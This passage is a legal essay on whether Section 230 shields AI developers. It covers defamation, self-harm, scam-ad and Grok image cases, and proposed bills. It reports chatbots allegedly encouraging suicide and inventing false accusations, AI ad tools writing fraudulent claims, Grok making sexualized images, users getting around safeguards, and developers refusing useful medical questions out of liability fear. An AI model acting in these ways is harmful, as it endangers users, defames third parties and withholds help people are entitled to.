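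Systems that retrieve documents and then paraphrase them have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection, because they can add statements that appear in none of the documents. Citing a source may make these false additions more credible. According to Baughman, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that Google's AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and cited sources that did not contain that claim.

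The argument for Section 230 protection is weakest when a model writes without any source documents. It is stronger when the model reproduces a passage from its training data or closely follows examples the user typed in.

A company can tune its model to be safer by hiring people to write better sample answers, but this makes the output look more like the company's own speech, which gives the company a legal incentive not to do it. Tuning the model on ratings from ordinary users would do less damage to the company's legal position, though users can also train a model to behave badly. Henderson and colleagues point out that this incentive resembles the problem that Section 230 was meant to solve.

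They propose a partial solution based on (c)(2), the good-faith moderation clause. They read it to mean that a company that wouldn't otherwise be liable shouldn't become liable because it tried to remove false statements. Baughman replies that (c)(2) assumes a company is moderating someone else's content. The text of (c)(2) doesn't clearly say so, and companion language elsewhere in Section 230 can't settle the question. But (c)(2) protects restricting material, so it fits a lawsuit over a chatbot's refusal to answer much better than one over a false answer that wasn't blocked.

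Section 230 can also protect one company but not another for the same output. Henderson and colleagues think a site that merely hosts other firms' models is probably protected for what those models produce, while the models' creators may not be. Lemley told Nover that liability generally falls on whoever deploys a model, but that much depends on whether the deploying company has tuned it. If a user copies a chatbot's reply into a Facebook post, Facebook is only hosting the post. Carson, who opposes protection for AI companies, accepts that Section 230 may still protect Facebook in that case.

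### From a quotation to an invention

The dentist example can illustrate most of the range of cases. Suppose first that a chatbot quotes a patient's review word for word: "She reuses needles." The patient made the accusation, so the test clearly favors protection, and the company can be almost as confident of it as a site that hosts the review. The company would be at serious risk of losing that protection if the software left out the patient's next sentence, "At least, I thought so until I asked her."

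Search snippets are nearly as safe. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man complained that a Google search result wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit held that Google's automated edits, such as removing spaces and changing the font, hadn't contributed materially to the alleged defamation. Other courts have ruled similarly. A snippet that reversed the meaning of the original page would be a harder case, for the same reason as the seizure advice.

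Suppose that 3 of the dentist's 40 reviews mention reused needles, and a shopping or review site uses a model to summarize them. "A few patients say she reuses needles" is probably protected. The wording is new, but the accusation came from the patients, and Volokh accepts that a program may keep its protection when it accurately restates existing material. "She reuses needles" turns three people's claims into a fact. It is probably not protected under the test, but that is much less certain, since the company can say that the patients supplied the substance. Whether a summary is protected is hard to predict because small changes of emphasis can matter a great deal.

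An accurate translation of a false review should be protected, and (f)(4) makes that conclusion fairly secure. But if a patient writes of a dentist, "No reutiliza las agujas" ("Doesn't reuse the needles"), and the translation software drops the "no," the software has created the libel. Judge Kozinski gave an almost identical example of an editor who deletes the word "not."

If a platform's AI tool rewrites an advertisement, a court would have to compare the original with the rewrite. If the seller claimed that a pill cures insomnia and the tool only made the sentence livelier, the test favors the platform. If the seller wrote that the pill "may help some people relax" and the tool changed this to "clinically proven to cure insomnia," the tool supplied the false claim. If the seller approved the new version, the seller is responsible too, but that doesn't clear the platform. These two cases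 are fairly clear, but most real advertisements will fall between them, and a judge may be unable to classify those without discovery.

The content of a user-designed chatbot character comes from at least two sources, the user and the model. *Human Problems* (Miers, 2026) describes how Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who later died by suicide, customized a Character.AI chatbot to resemble Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. A user who writes a character's description is the information content provider for that description. But the model produces the character's lines, so the test points against protection for a harmful line that the description didn't call for. The answer is less certain if the user created the character solely to say something unlawful. A researcher who worked on the Setzer case against Character.AI told Nolan that, as of October 2025, the company had not used Section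 230 as a defense. That suggests its lawyers doubted the argument, though they may have had tactical reasons to prefer others.

The invented fine is the clearest case against Section 230 protection, because the accusation came from the company's model and not from any patient, website or user. To rule that the company is protected, a court would have to hold either that asking a question makes the user the author of the answer, or that the people who wrote the training text are responsible for a claim none of them made.

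The company has a stronger defense if the user asked for the lie. Suppose a man gets around the chatbot's safeguards and has it write a news story about the dentist's fine for reusing needles. Miers told Reason that it would be hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately circumvents reasonable safeguards. However, subsection (c)(1) contains no test of reasonable effort, so a judge would still have to determine which parts of the story came from the user and which came from the model. The man supplied the claim that the dentist was fined for reusing needles. If the model added a fake quotation from an infected patient, the company could be protected for the man's claim but not for the quotation.

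## What courts have decided about AI tools and chatbots

On March 24, 2026, a federal judge in California ruled on two lawsuits over the same kind of stock scam, in which Meta invoked Section 230 as a defense. The judge dismissed the case in which Meta's software had allegedly only spread the fraudulent advertisements, but refused to dismiss the one in which Meta's AI tools had allegedly written part of them. The two rulings are the closest thing so far to a controlled test of how Section 230 applies to generative AI.

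### One judge and two stock scams

In both scams, criminals advertised investment groups on Facebook and Instagram using the names and faces of real financial experts. People who clicked joined a WhatsApp group, where the scammers urged them to buy a Chinese penny stock. Once the price had risen, the scammers' partners sold their shares and the price collapsed.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* had bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings that ended up nearly worthless. They blamed three of Meta's advertising tools, which Chief Judge Richard Seeborg described in passages reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026):

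- Flexible Format chooses which of an advertiser's images to show, and where and how to show them.
- Dynamic Creative mixes the advertiser's pictures, text and audio into new combinations for different viewers.
- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text and alter images.

The scammers allegedly used these tools to run at least 86 versions of advertisements featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known market analyst at Bank of America.

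Advantage+ Creative weakened Meta's defense the most. When a Reuters journalist asked it for an advertisement about making 10 percent a week, it also produced lines he hadn't asked for, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything objectionable. Seeborg accepted that the tool needed "inspiration from the scammers," but wrote that the new language was "still the creation of Meta." He found it plausible that Meta had written some of the false statements, so Section 230 did not justify dismissal.

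In the other case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, decided by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in 2026, financial professionals sued Meta over advertisements in which scammers impersonated them. Some used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida adviser, along with invented quotations, to promote a company called Pheton Holdings. According to the ruling, the complaint said that the scammers had "uploaded creative assets" themselves. It blamed Meta for using software to show the advertisements to more people. Seeborg followed *Dyroff* and *Grindr* and held that spreading a fraud didn't make Meta its author.

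The main difference between the two cases was in what the lawyers alleged. The scammers who impersonated Suddeth may also have used Advantage+ Creative, but he didn't allege that in his complaint. Seeborg gave the plaintiffs 21 days to file an amended complaint. The two rulings are good evidence of what a plaintiff has to allege, but they don't show that Meta behaved differently in the two scams.

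Suddeth's injury also differed from the investors'. They lost money because they believed false promises, which an AI tool can embellish, whereas he objected to the use of his name and face, which the scammers had chosen. That difference might have weakened his case even if he had mentioned the AI tools, though *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) suggests otherwise. In that case, scammers had impersonated a prominent businessman to sell cryptocurrency investments. Another judge of the same court refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because there was a factual dispute about Meta's role in deciding what the finished advertisements looked like.

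Seeborg read *Forrest* as holding that it was enough for Meta to have optimized an advertisement's appearance to attract more clicks. That reading is hard to reconcile with the material-contribution test, since a brighter background doesn't make a false promise any more false. *Bouck* fits that test better because Meta's tool allegedly wrote false promises of its own.

But spreading content can itself be unlawful. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court held that Section 230 didn't block a discrimination claim over how Facebook's software delivered advertisements. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) explains that the algorithms themselves had allegedly made discriminatory decisions. An ordinary insurance advertisement is lawful, so if the software withholds it from women, the discrimination comes from the software. In *Suddeth*, the advertisements were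 already fraudulent before Meta's software delivered them.

A platform doesn't lose its Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate posts either, according to a 2024 ruling from the same federal court. As Crowell describes *Ryan v. X Corp.*, the judge found no authority for denying protection on that basis. This makes sense, since software that removes a post adds nothing to it.

### Is an AI tool neutral if it treats everyone alike?

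Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who wrote about *Bouck* for the firm Katten, think Meta should have kept its protection because a generative tool depends on what the user types and works the same way whether the user is honest or not. They consider it as neutral as a tool that suggests keywords. But Advantage+ Creative allegedly wrote the sentences itself, whereas a keyword tool leaves the advertiser to choose the words. If so, it wrote dishonest advertisers' false claims, even though it works the same way for honest ones.

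Their more practical concern is that Seeborg described Meta as the advertisements' creator, when he could have said only that it contributed to them. The distinction doesn't matter under Section 230, but it could matter for the claim itself. Someone who helps with another person's fraud is usually liable only if they knew about it, but a company can be liable under federal law for its own false advertising even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

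The investors in *Bouck* claimed that Meta had knowingly helped the scammers. Meta replied that it relied heavily on automated review and hadn't known what the advertisements said. Seeborg rejected this, calling the advertisements "facially ridiculous." One promised free tips that would earn three or four times as much in a day as US shares earn in an average year. He wrote that Meta couldn't claim ignorance just because it had left the review to "some software program." *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes him for moving too quickly past the question of when a company knows what its software has processed. The criticism is fair, and the same question arises whenever someone tells a chatbot about a plan to hurt people.

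### How the winning argument ended the case

On June 11, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998. That law bars large state-law class actions over false statements connected with the purchase of certain securities. Congress passed it to stop investors from using state law to avoid the strict requirements for federal securities lawsuits.

To overcome Meta's Section 230 defense, the investors had said that Meta helped write the lies. But a claim that a defendant's lies led someone to buy a stock is a classic securities claim, and the investors had brought theirs under state law. They argued that the advertisements had only drawn them into the WhatsApp groups and weren't important to their decision to buy. Seeborg answered that if the false statements mattered, the securities law barred the suit, and if the statements didn't matter, the investors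 had no case against Meta.

A second judge dismissed two similar lawsuits on the same ground in July. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the *Bouck* plaintiffs could in theory bring a federal securities claim but probably won't, because such claims are hard to plead. That ground for dismissal applies only to securities cases, so it wouldn't stop a suit by people who bought fake pills through advertisements that Meta's tool wrote. The June ruling also didn't retract what Seeborg had said about Section 230, although his opinion doesn't bind other judges.

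In *Suddeth*, Seeborg didn't apply Section 230 to the advisers' contract claim. He still dismissed it, because Meta said in its terms only that it "aim[s]" to protect people from scams and promised nothing specific.

### Chatbot companies mostly use other defenses

Chatbots write whole replies, whereas Meta's advertising tools worked on text a customer had supplied, so chatbot makers have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection. Most chatbot litigation has been about issues other than Section 230. As late as August 2026, Crowell called it "an issue of first impression" whether the statute protects features that use generative AI to evaluate, transform or summarize content, meaning courts had yet to settle it.

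| Case | Did the company rely on Section 230? | Result or latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (self-harm) | No | Most claims survived in May 2025, and the parties later settled. |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (self-harm) | Reportedly, among several defenses | OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. |
| Florida State University shooting (violence) | Not among its reported arguments | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September 2026. |
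| *Walters v. OpenAI* (defamation) | No | OpenAI won in May 2025 without a trial. |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (defamation) | Not in its motion to dismiss | The judge denied the motion in July 2026. |
| Grok class action (sexual images) | Not in its reported motions | xAI asked to move the case to Texas and pause it. |

### Self-harm

Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. She alleged that Character.AI had programmed its chatbots to pose as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover," as quoted in Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). She sued Google because she considered it a co-creator of the technology.

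Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred all the plaintiff's claims because they challenged expressive speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress against the company but allowed others, including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She also found it plausible that the companies owed users a duty of care, because the dangers of a chatbot that seems human were foreseeable.

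Conway allowed product-liability claims to the extent that Garcia blamed defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Judges make a similar distinction in social media cases, where it largely determines whether Section 230 applies, because users wrote the posts. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, so Section 230 doesn't automatically bar a claim based on the words themselves. The First Amendment may still bar it, as may the rule in many states that ideas aren't products.

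Character.AI may have chosen not to raise Section 230 partly because of its First Amendment defense. The two defenses are in tension unless the company relies on its users' right to receive information, which doesn't depend on who is speaking. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no appeals court will review Conway's ruling.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed misuse, noting that its terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had urged him many times to seek help.

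OpenAI reportedly also listed Section 230 among its defenses. Little can be inferred from this about whether the defense will succeed, because defendants can lose a defense by leaving it out of their answer, so their lawyers tend to include every one they might want later. OpenAI's argument about misuse is probably more important. But a judge can seldom decide before discovery whether a company should have foreseen that a distressed teenager would get around its safeguards, because that is a question of fact.

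Such lawsuits are becoming more common. In July 2026, a California man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Like Garcia, he blames a lack of safeguards.

### The Florida State University shooting

In these self-harm cases, the person harmed was the chatbot's user. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has a harder case, because the gunman was the one using ChatGPT. She says it helped him plan the attack.

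OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida in September 2026 to dismiss a widow's lawsuit over the Florida State University (FSU) shooting. It argued that it couldn't have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI also raised the First Amendment, and the widow replied that it can't shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

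Courts are often reluctant to hold a business responsible for a customer's crime against a stranger. New York's highest court relied on a similar idea in November when it rejected the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit over the Buffalo shooting. That decision doesn't bind a court applying Florida law, and the widow could benefit from a difference in the facts, because a chatbot receives people's questions and answers them, while a social media feed shows them posts.

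How much that helps her depends on what the gunman typed. If he described his plan, she can argue, as Seeborg did about Meta's advertisement review, that a company can't deny knowledge of messages just because it left software to read them. If he asked only about campus opening hours or how a firearm works, a student or a hunter could have asked the same questions. A duty to warn the police about all such questions would produce many false alarms and a great deal of surveillance.

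### False accusations

*Walters v. OpenAI* began when a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit. The answer included a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023, and the court decided the case under ordinary defamation law in May 2025.

OpenAI won for two main reasons. First, the court concluded that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact, since ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could be wrong and the journalist himself hadn't believed the answer. Second, the court found that OpenAI wasn't at fault. The company had worked hard to reduce such errors, and Walters had no evidence that anyone there could have known this answer would probably be false.

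The reasoning about warnings could be taken too far. A newspaper can't avoid libel suits by printing on its front page that some of its articles may be wrong, and people use chatbots because they expect most answers to be right. The result is easier to defend on the facts of the case, because the only known reader was a journalist who could check the accusation and did. Other readers may act on a false accusation without checking it, as when someone choosing a dentist reads one and books with someone else.

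The activist Robby Starbuck has gotten further against Google. He lists 22 false statements that its AI products allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including that he had sexually assaulted women, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Google didn't contend that any of them was true, and it assumed for the purposes of its motion that a chatbot's output can be defamatory. It argued that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who received the statements, hadn't shown that Google acted with "actual malice," and hadn't alleged the damage that Tennessee law requires.

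As a public figure, Starbuck has to prove actual malice, meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. In *Starbuck v. Google*, Adams (2026) gave weight to two notices Starbuck had sent to Google's legal department before the 22 statements appeared. She reasoned that if the notices identified the same falsehoods and the responsible staff did nothing, that could be evidence of malice. A complaint like this may be a plaintiff's best evidence against a company whose own software generates the accusation, although under *Zeran* it does not make a service liable for hosting a user's post.

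Other evidence that Adams accepted is much weaker. Starbuck says Google's AI told him that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on a chatbot he accused of constantly making things up. That is a good objection because a language model doesn't normally have access to a company's usage records or know its executives' motives. But Delaware judges must let a claim proceed if success is reasonably conceivable, a lower standard than in federal court, and Adams wouldn't rule out the possibility before discovery.

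Adams distinguished *Walters* mainly because the Georgia court ruled after discovery, when it knew which warnings the journalist had seen. Google's warnings weren't part of Starbuck's complaint, and Adams refused to assume what they said or who had seen them. Google may still win on the same grounds as OpenAI did. Starbuck also sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the January 6 riot, but he later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

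The maker of a chatbot can't delete a false statement the way a company can delete a false post it hosts, because the model may word the statement differently each time. The maker can block all answers about a person, which also removes the accurate ones, or filter particular accusations, which misses some of the variations. Google complained that Starbuck hadn't said what the company should have done. Adams found no rule requiring Starbuck to say so at this stage, though a jury may well want to know.

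### Sexual images made by Grok

Grok was built into X, so users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly. A South Carolina woman posted a picture of herself fully clothed on January 2, 2026. The next day she found that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, according to Hendrix (2026). She filed a proposed class action against xAI in California three weeks later.

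Other cases followed:

- Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI over sexual deepfakes of her, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. In July a New York judge refused to pause the transfer to Texas of what appears to be the same case (Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)).
- Three Tennessee teenagers sued in California in March, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, described it as a possible test of Section 230.
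- Virginia and Oregon sued in November, according to Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*. Part of their case is in the headline of Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

So far xAI has focused on where and when courts should hear these claims. In the class action, it argues that X's terms of service require users to sue in northern Texas and that three plaintiffs accepted the terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice. It has also asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings. The plaintiffs respond that xAI hasn't shown what each of them saw or agreed to. In KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, Goldman said the company was "doing a form of judge shopping."

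If xAI invokes Section 230, its best argument is that users supplied what made the images unlawful, because they picked the photographs and typed instructions such as "Remove her clothes." In July, xAI filed its first lawsuit against a user, a South Carolina man who allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). The suit supports xAI's position that users are to blame. But a user and a company can both be responsible for the same image, so proving the user's guilt wouldn't clear xAI.

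The plaintiffs can use Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck*. Grok wouldn't have made the images without the users' requests, but it did make them, and the original photographs contained no nudity. The states' allegation about a "spicy mode" could also help. If xAI built a feature to produce nudity, it looks less like a site offering a blank comment box and more like Accusearch, which lost its protection because it specifically sought unlawful material.

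X may have a separate defense as the site that hosted the images, but when Grok itself posts an image, X has to argue that Grok's output came from "another" information content provider, although Musk's companies have merged. That issue doesn't arise for one plaintiff in the class action, whose father allegedly used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor. Those images never appeared on X, so her claim concerns only the making of them.

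### What a plaintiff still has to prove

Section 230 is a defense, so a plaintiff who defeats it must still prove her claim. Suppose the dentist sues over the chatbot's invented story that regulators fined her for reusing needles, and a judge rules that Section 230 doesn't apply. She must show that someone else read the story, and she will lose if her only evidence is an answer she got by asking about herself. She must also overcome the argument from *Walters* that a reader who saw the warnings wouldn't have believed the story. Finally, she must prove that the company was at least careless, and the company will reply that it tested the model and that no one can prevent every error.

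She would have a stronger case if she had reported the falsehood and the chatbot had kept repeating it to patients. The company could then no longer say it had no way of knowing, and a patient who canceled an appointment could testify that she believed the story.

Plaintiffs who claim physical harm face other legal obstacles. Setzer's mother had to persuade a judge that Character.AI owed her son a duty of care. At trial she would also have had to prove that the chatbot caused his death, which can be hard because people who die by suicide have often been in distress for other reasons. The Florida widow has to connect OpenAI to a crime that someone else chose to commit.

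AI companies can therefore win many of these cases without Section 230, but winning takes longer and costs more. OpenAI took almost two years to defeat Walters's claim, which was about one false answer that its only known reader didn't believe.

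## Whether AI developers should have a liability shield

A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot what he can take for back pain. It recommends a high daily dose of ibuprofen and doesn't mention that the two drugs together can cause dangerous bleeding. He follows the advice and ends up in the hospital.

Section 230 probably doesn't protect the chatbot's developer if the man sues, because no website or other user supplied the recommendation. Whether Congress should protect the developer is a separate question. Without a shield, the developer would be liable only if the man proved his case under ordinary law. A shield would block his claim even if he could prove that the developer was careless.

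### What a developer can do that a host can't

Representative Goodlatte argued in 1995 that no company could edit everything on a bulletin board, and an AI developer can't have its staff read every chatbot reply either. But a host also doesn't control the millions of people who write its posts, and Prodigy had no way to test its users before they posted. A chatbot's replies all come from a model that the developer trained and can test before release. For example, the developer can ask the model 10,000 questions about common drugs, have pharmacists grade the answers, and retrain it if it misses drug interactions.

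Testing can't reveal every error a model will make, because people phrase questions in endless ways and chance affects the model's wording. A developer may know that its model misses one drug interaction in 500 without knowing which answer will be wrong next. Drug makers are in a similar position when they know how often a side effect occurs but not which patient will have it. Courts can still ask whether the company did enough about the risk, so the inability to foresee every output is a weak reason for immunity, though it is a good reason not to demand perfection.

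Cox's argument that the law shouldn't punish companies for screening applies better to AI. A developer that tests its model on questions about warfarin creates a record of the failures, and a plaintiff can get that record in discovery. If developers were liable only for dangers they knew about, they would have a reason not to test, just as Prodigy had a reason not to screen posts. Making them liable for dangers they should have foreseen removes most of that incentive, because not knowing about a danger would be no defense.

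Unlike the victim of a user's post, the man on warfarin also has no other author to sue.

### Care and refusals

A developer worried about lawsuits might make its chatbot refuse to answer useful questions. Suppose each answer about medicines earns the developer 1 cent and is worth $2 to the user. One answer in 100,000 causes an injury that costs $50,000, which averages 50 cents an answer. Users as a group are much better off with the chatbot, but a developer that pays for every injury loses 49 cents an answer. It will have the chatbot refuse these questions unless it can make the answers safer.

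Suppose that extra testing costs 0.2 cents an answer and reduces injuries to one in 10 million. Expected damages fall to 0.5 cents an answer, so a developer that has to pay for injuries will do the testing, answer the questions and earn 0.3 cents. With a complete shield, it would earn 1 cent without the testing and 0.8 cents with it, so only its reputation would give it a reason to test.

In theory, a negligence rule works well because a developer pays only if it skipped a precaution that was worth the cost. In practice, the developer can't be sure what a jury will consider careful. Refusing to answer a question costs it a cent, and people who get no answer seldom have grounds to sue. Developers are therefore likely to be somewhat too cautious, which would most hurt people who can't easily see a doctor.

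The White House raised a related concern in its March 2026 framework for AI legislation, warning against "open-ended liability, that could give rise to excessive litigation," as quoted by the news site Digital Health Insights. Congress could address this by defining what care developers must take, while keeping developers who take no care liable.

Users may share the blame. If the chatbot asked the man about other medicines and he lied, the developer shouldn't have to pay for all of the harm. But courts in most states can already reduce damages when a plaintiff was partly at fault, so this doesn't require a shield. He is harder to blame if he didn't think to mention warfarin. A pharmacist would have asked, and a developer can train a chatbot to ask too.

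### Small developers and openly released models

A lawsuit that costs $500,000 to defend could close a startup that did nothing wrong. But a company with few assets can cause far more harm than it could pay for, so liability already gives it too little reason to be careful. A liability shield would give it even less. A clear testing standard would help small developers at less risk to the public than a shield.

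Many small companies build an app on someone else's model instead of training their own. They can't train that model on drug interactions, but they can choose a better one or block medical questions.

Openly released models are the hardest case. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, change and run the model, and the developer can't see conversations, filter replies or recall copies. It therefore has less control than a host, which can at least delete a post. Before release, though, it can train and test the model like any other developer, and it chooses whether to release it. It seems fair to hold the developer responsible for dangers that testing would have revealed, and whoever runs the model responsible for how they use it.

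That division doesn't settle who should pay for harm caused by a predictable change to a model, such as someone removing its safeguards. A developer that is always liable may stop releasing models openly, which would hurt researchers and smaller competitors. But if developers are never liable, victims may be unable to sue anyone who can afford to pay.

### Would a shield repeat the history of social media?

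Supporters of AI liability often cite social media as a warning. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes Hailey Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, as saying "we must not repeat the same mistakes with AI." The strength of this comparison depends on the evidence that Section 230 caused social media's harms.

The evidence is strongest for unlawful posts that a company knew about and left up. Without Section 230, Cecilia Barnes's first letter would have given Yahoo a legal reason to remove the fake profiles.

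Section 230 is probably part of the reason Meta didn't factor victims' claims into its decisions about scam ads, but the scams also flourished in Britain, where the statute doesn't apply.

Most political misinformation, hateful speech and extreme dieting videos would probably have spread even without Section 230, because they are usually lawful. Senator Josh Hawley used the analogy least convincingly in a 2023 speech, when he complained that technology companies "censor the living daylights out of anybody they don't like" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023). A private company could remove those posts without Section 230.

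Compulsive use is the hardest harm to trace to Section 230. The law probably delayed lawsuits like K.G.M.'s by making lawyers reluctant to bring them. But plaintiffs would also have needed evidence that particular features make people ill, and that evidence is still incomplete. Under any liability rule, companies that earn money from attention would have wanted people to keep scrolling.

The history of social media is therefore a good reason for Congress not to protect AI companies that ignore known, unlawful harm, though it doesn't show that liability would have prevented everything people dislike about Facebook. It also shows how hard a shield is to remove, since Congress has not changed Section 230(c)(1) since 1996 despite years of complaints from both parties. If lawmakers do give AI developers a shield, they would be wise to include an expiration date, so that its defenders have to argue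 for renewing it.

### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced this bill, S. 1993, in June 2023. It would have removed Section 230 protection against civil claims and criminal charges involving the use or provision of generative AI, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, from Hawley's office. Blumenthal said AI companies should have to "take responsibility for business decisions as they're developing products."

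The bill would have removed a defense without setting a new standard of care. The man on warfarin would still have had to sue under state law, and the bill would have helped him little, because the defense would probably have failed without it. The bill would have had more effect on content that a user and a company produce together. If a platform's AI tool corrected the spelling in a user's libelous post, the platform might have lost its protection against a libel claim, even though the correction did not make the post libelous.

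That breadth gives some support to a coalition's objections to the bill. TechFreedom organized a letter whose signers included the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). In the letter, the coalition warned of threats to "freedom of expression, content moderation, and innovation."

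The prediction about innovation has held up less well. R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* argued that the bill "could stop the next digital revolution before it starts." Generative AI has since grown very quickly, although courts still haven't settled whether the statute protects it, and several chatbot makers have defended lawsuits without relying on the statute. Investors may have been counting on protection that the bill would have ruled out, but the industry evidently didn't need to be certain of that protection to grow.

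On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). The bill expired with that Congress, and LegiScan's *US SB1993* lists it as dead.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. Durbin said that lawsuits would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

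The man on warfarin could try any of four claims:

- **Careless design.** "Design" includes choosing training data, testing and fine-tuning. He would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, such as a chatbot that asks about other medicines first. He could skip this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable."
- **Inadequate warnings.** He would have to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. A general notice that the chatbot isn't a doctor might not be enough.
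- **A broken promise about the product.** This would help him if the developer had advertised that its chatbot checks for drug interactions.
- **A defective and unreasonably dangerous product.** Here the developer would be strictly liable, meaning liable even if it had taken "all possible care."

The last claim could undo the balance struck by the others, because the bill requires proof of a better design only for the careless-design claim. Judges might read a similar requirement into the word "defective." If they didn't, a developer could test its model thoroughly and still owe damages for nearly any harmful answer, which would bring back the incentive to refuse medical questions.

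The bill also defines AI systems broadly. The definition includes programs that make recommendations using any "algorithmic or computational methods," which seems to cover social media feeds, and the bill has no exemption for small developers. A platform could still invoke Section 230 against a claim over recommended posts, since the bill doesn't mention that statute.

A small company that builds an app on another developer's model would get some protection. A judge would have to dismiss it from the case if the developer was also a defendant and could pay, unless the company had substantially modified the model or deliberately misused it. But if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the company could be liable in the developer's place.

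Developers of open models get less protection. They could avoid strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's modification, but only if they hadn't authorized or "reasonably anticipated" the change. A developer that expects people to remove its safeguards might not qualify.

The act would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. The National Law Review, a legal news site, notes that this raises concerns about fairness and due process. Applying the act to past harm also can't make companies more careful about products they have already released. States could keep stronger protections. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and in late August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced.

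### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act* in June 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to pair a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency requirement.

The shield applies only when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client. The developer must publish a model card that describes the training data, test results and limitations. It must also publish a model specification that includes its hidden instructions to the model and its guidance to the people who rate answers, and it must tell professionals about known failures. The shield does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct by the developer.

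The man on warfarin asked the chatbot himself, so the bill wouldn't affect his case. If his doctor had asked it and passed on the advice, a developer that met the bill's conditions would be immune, and the man would have to sue the doctor. Lummis has a reasonable case, because a doctor can check the man's prescriptions and has a professional duty to do so. She said the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025)).

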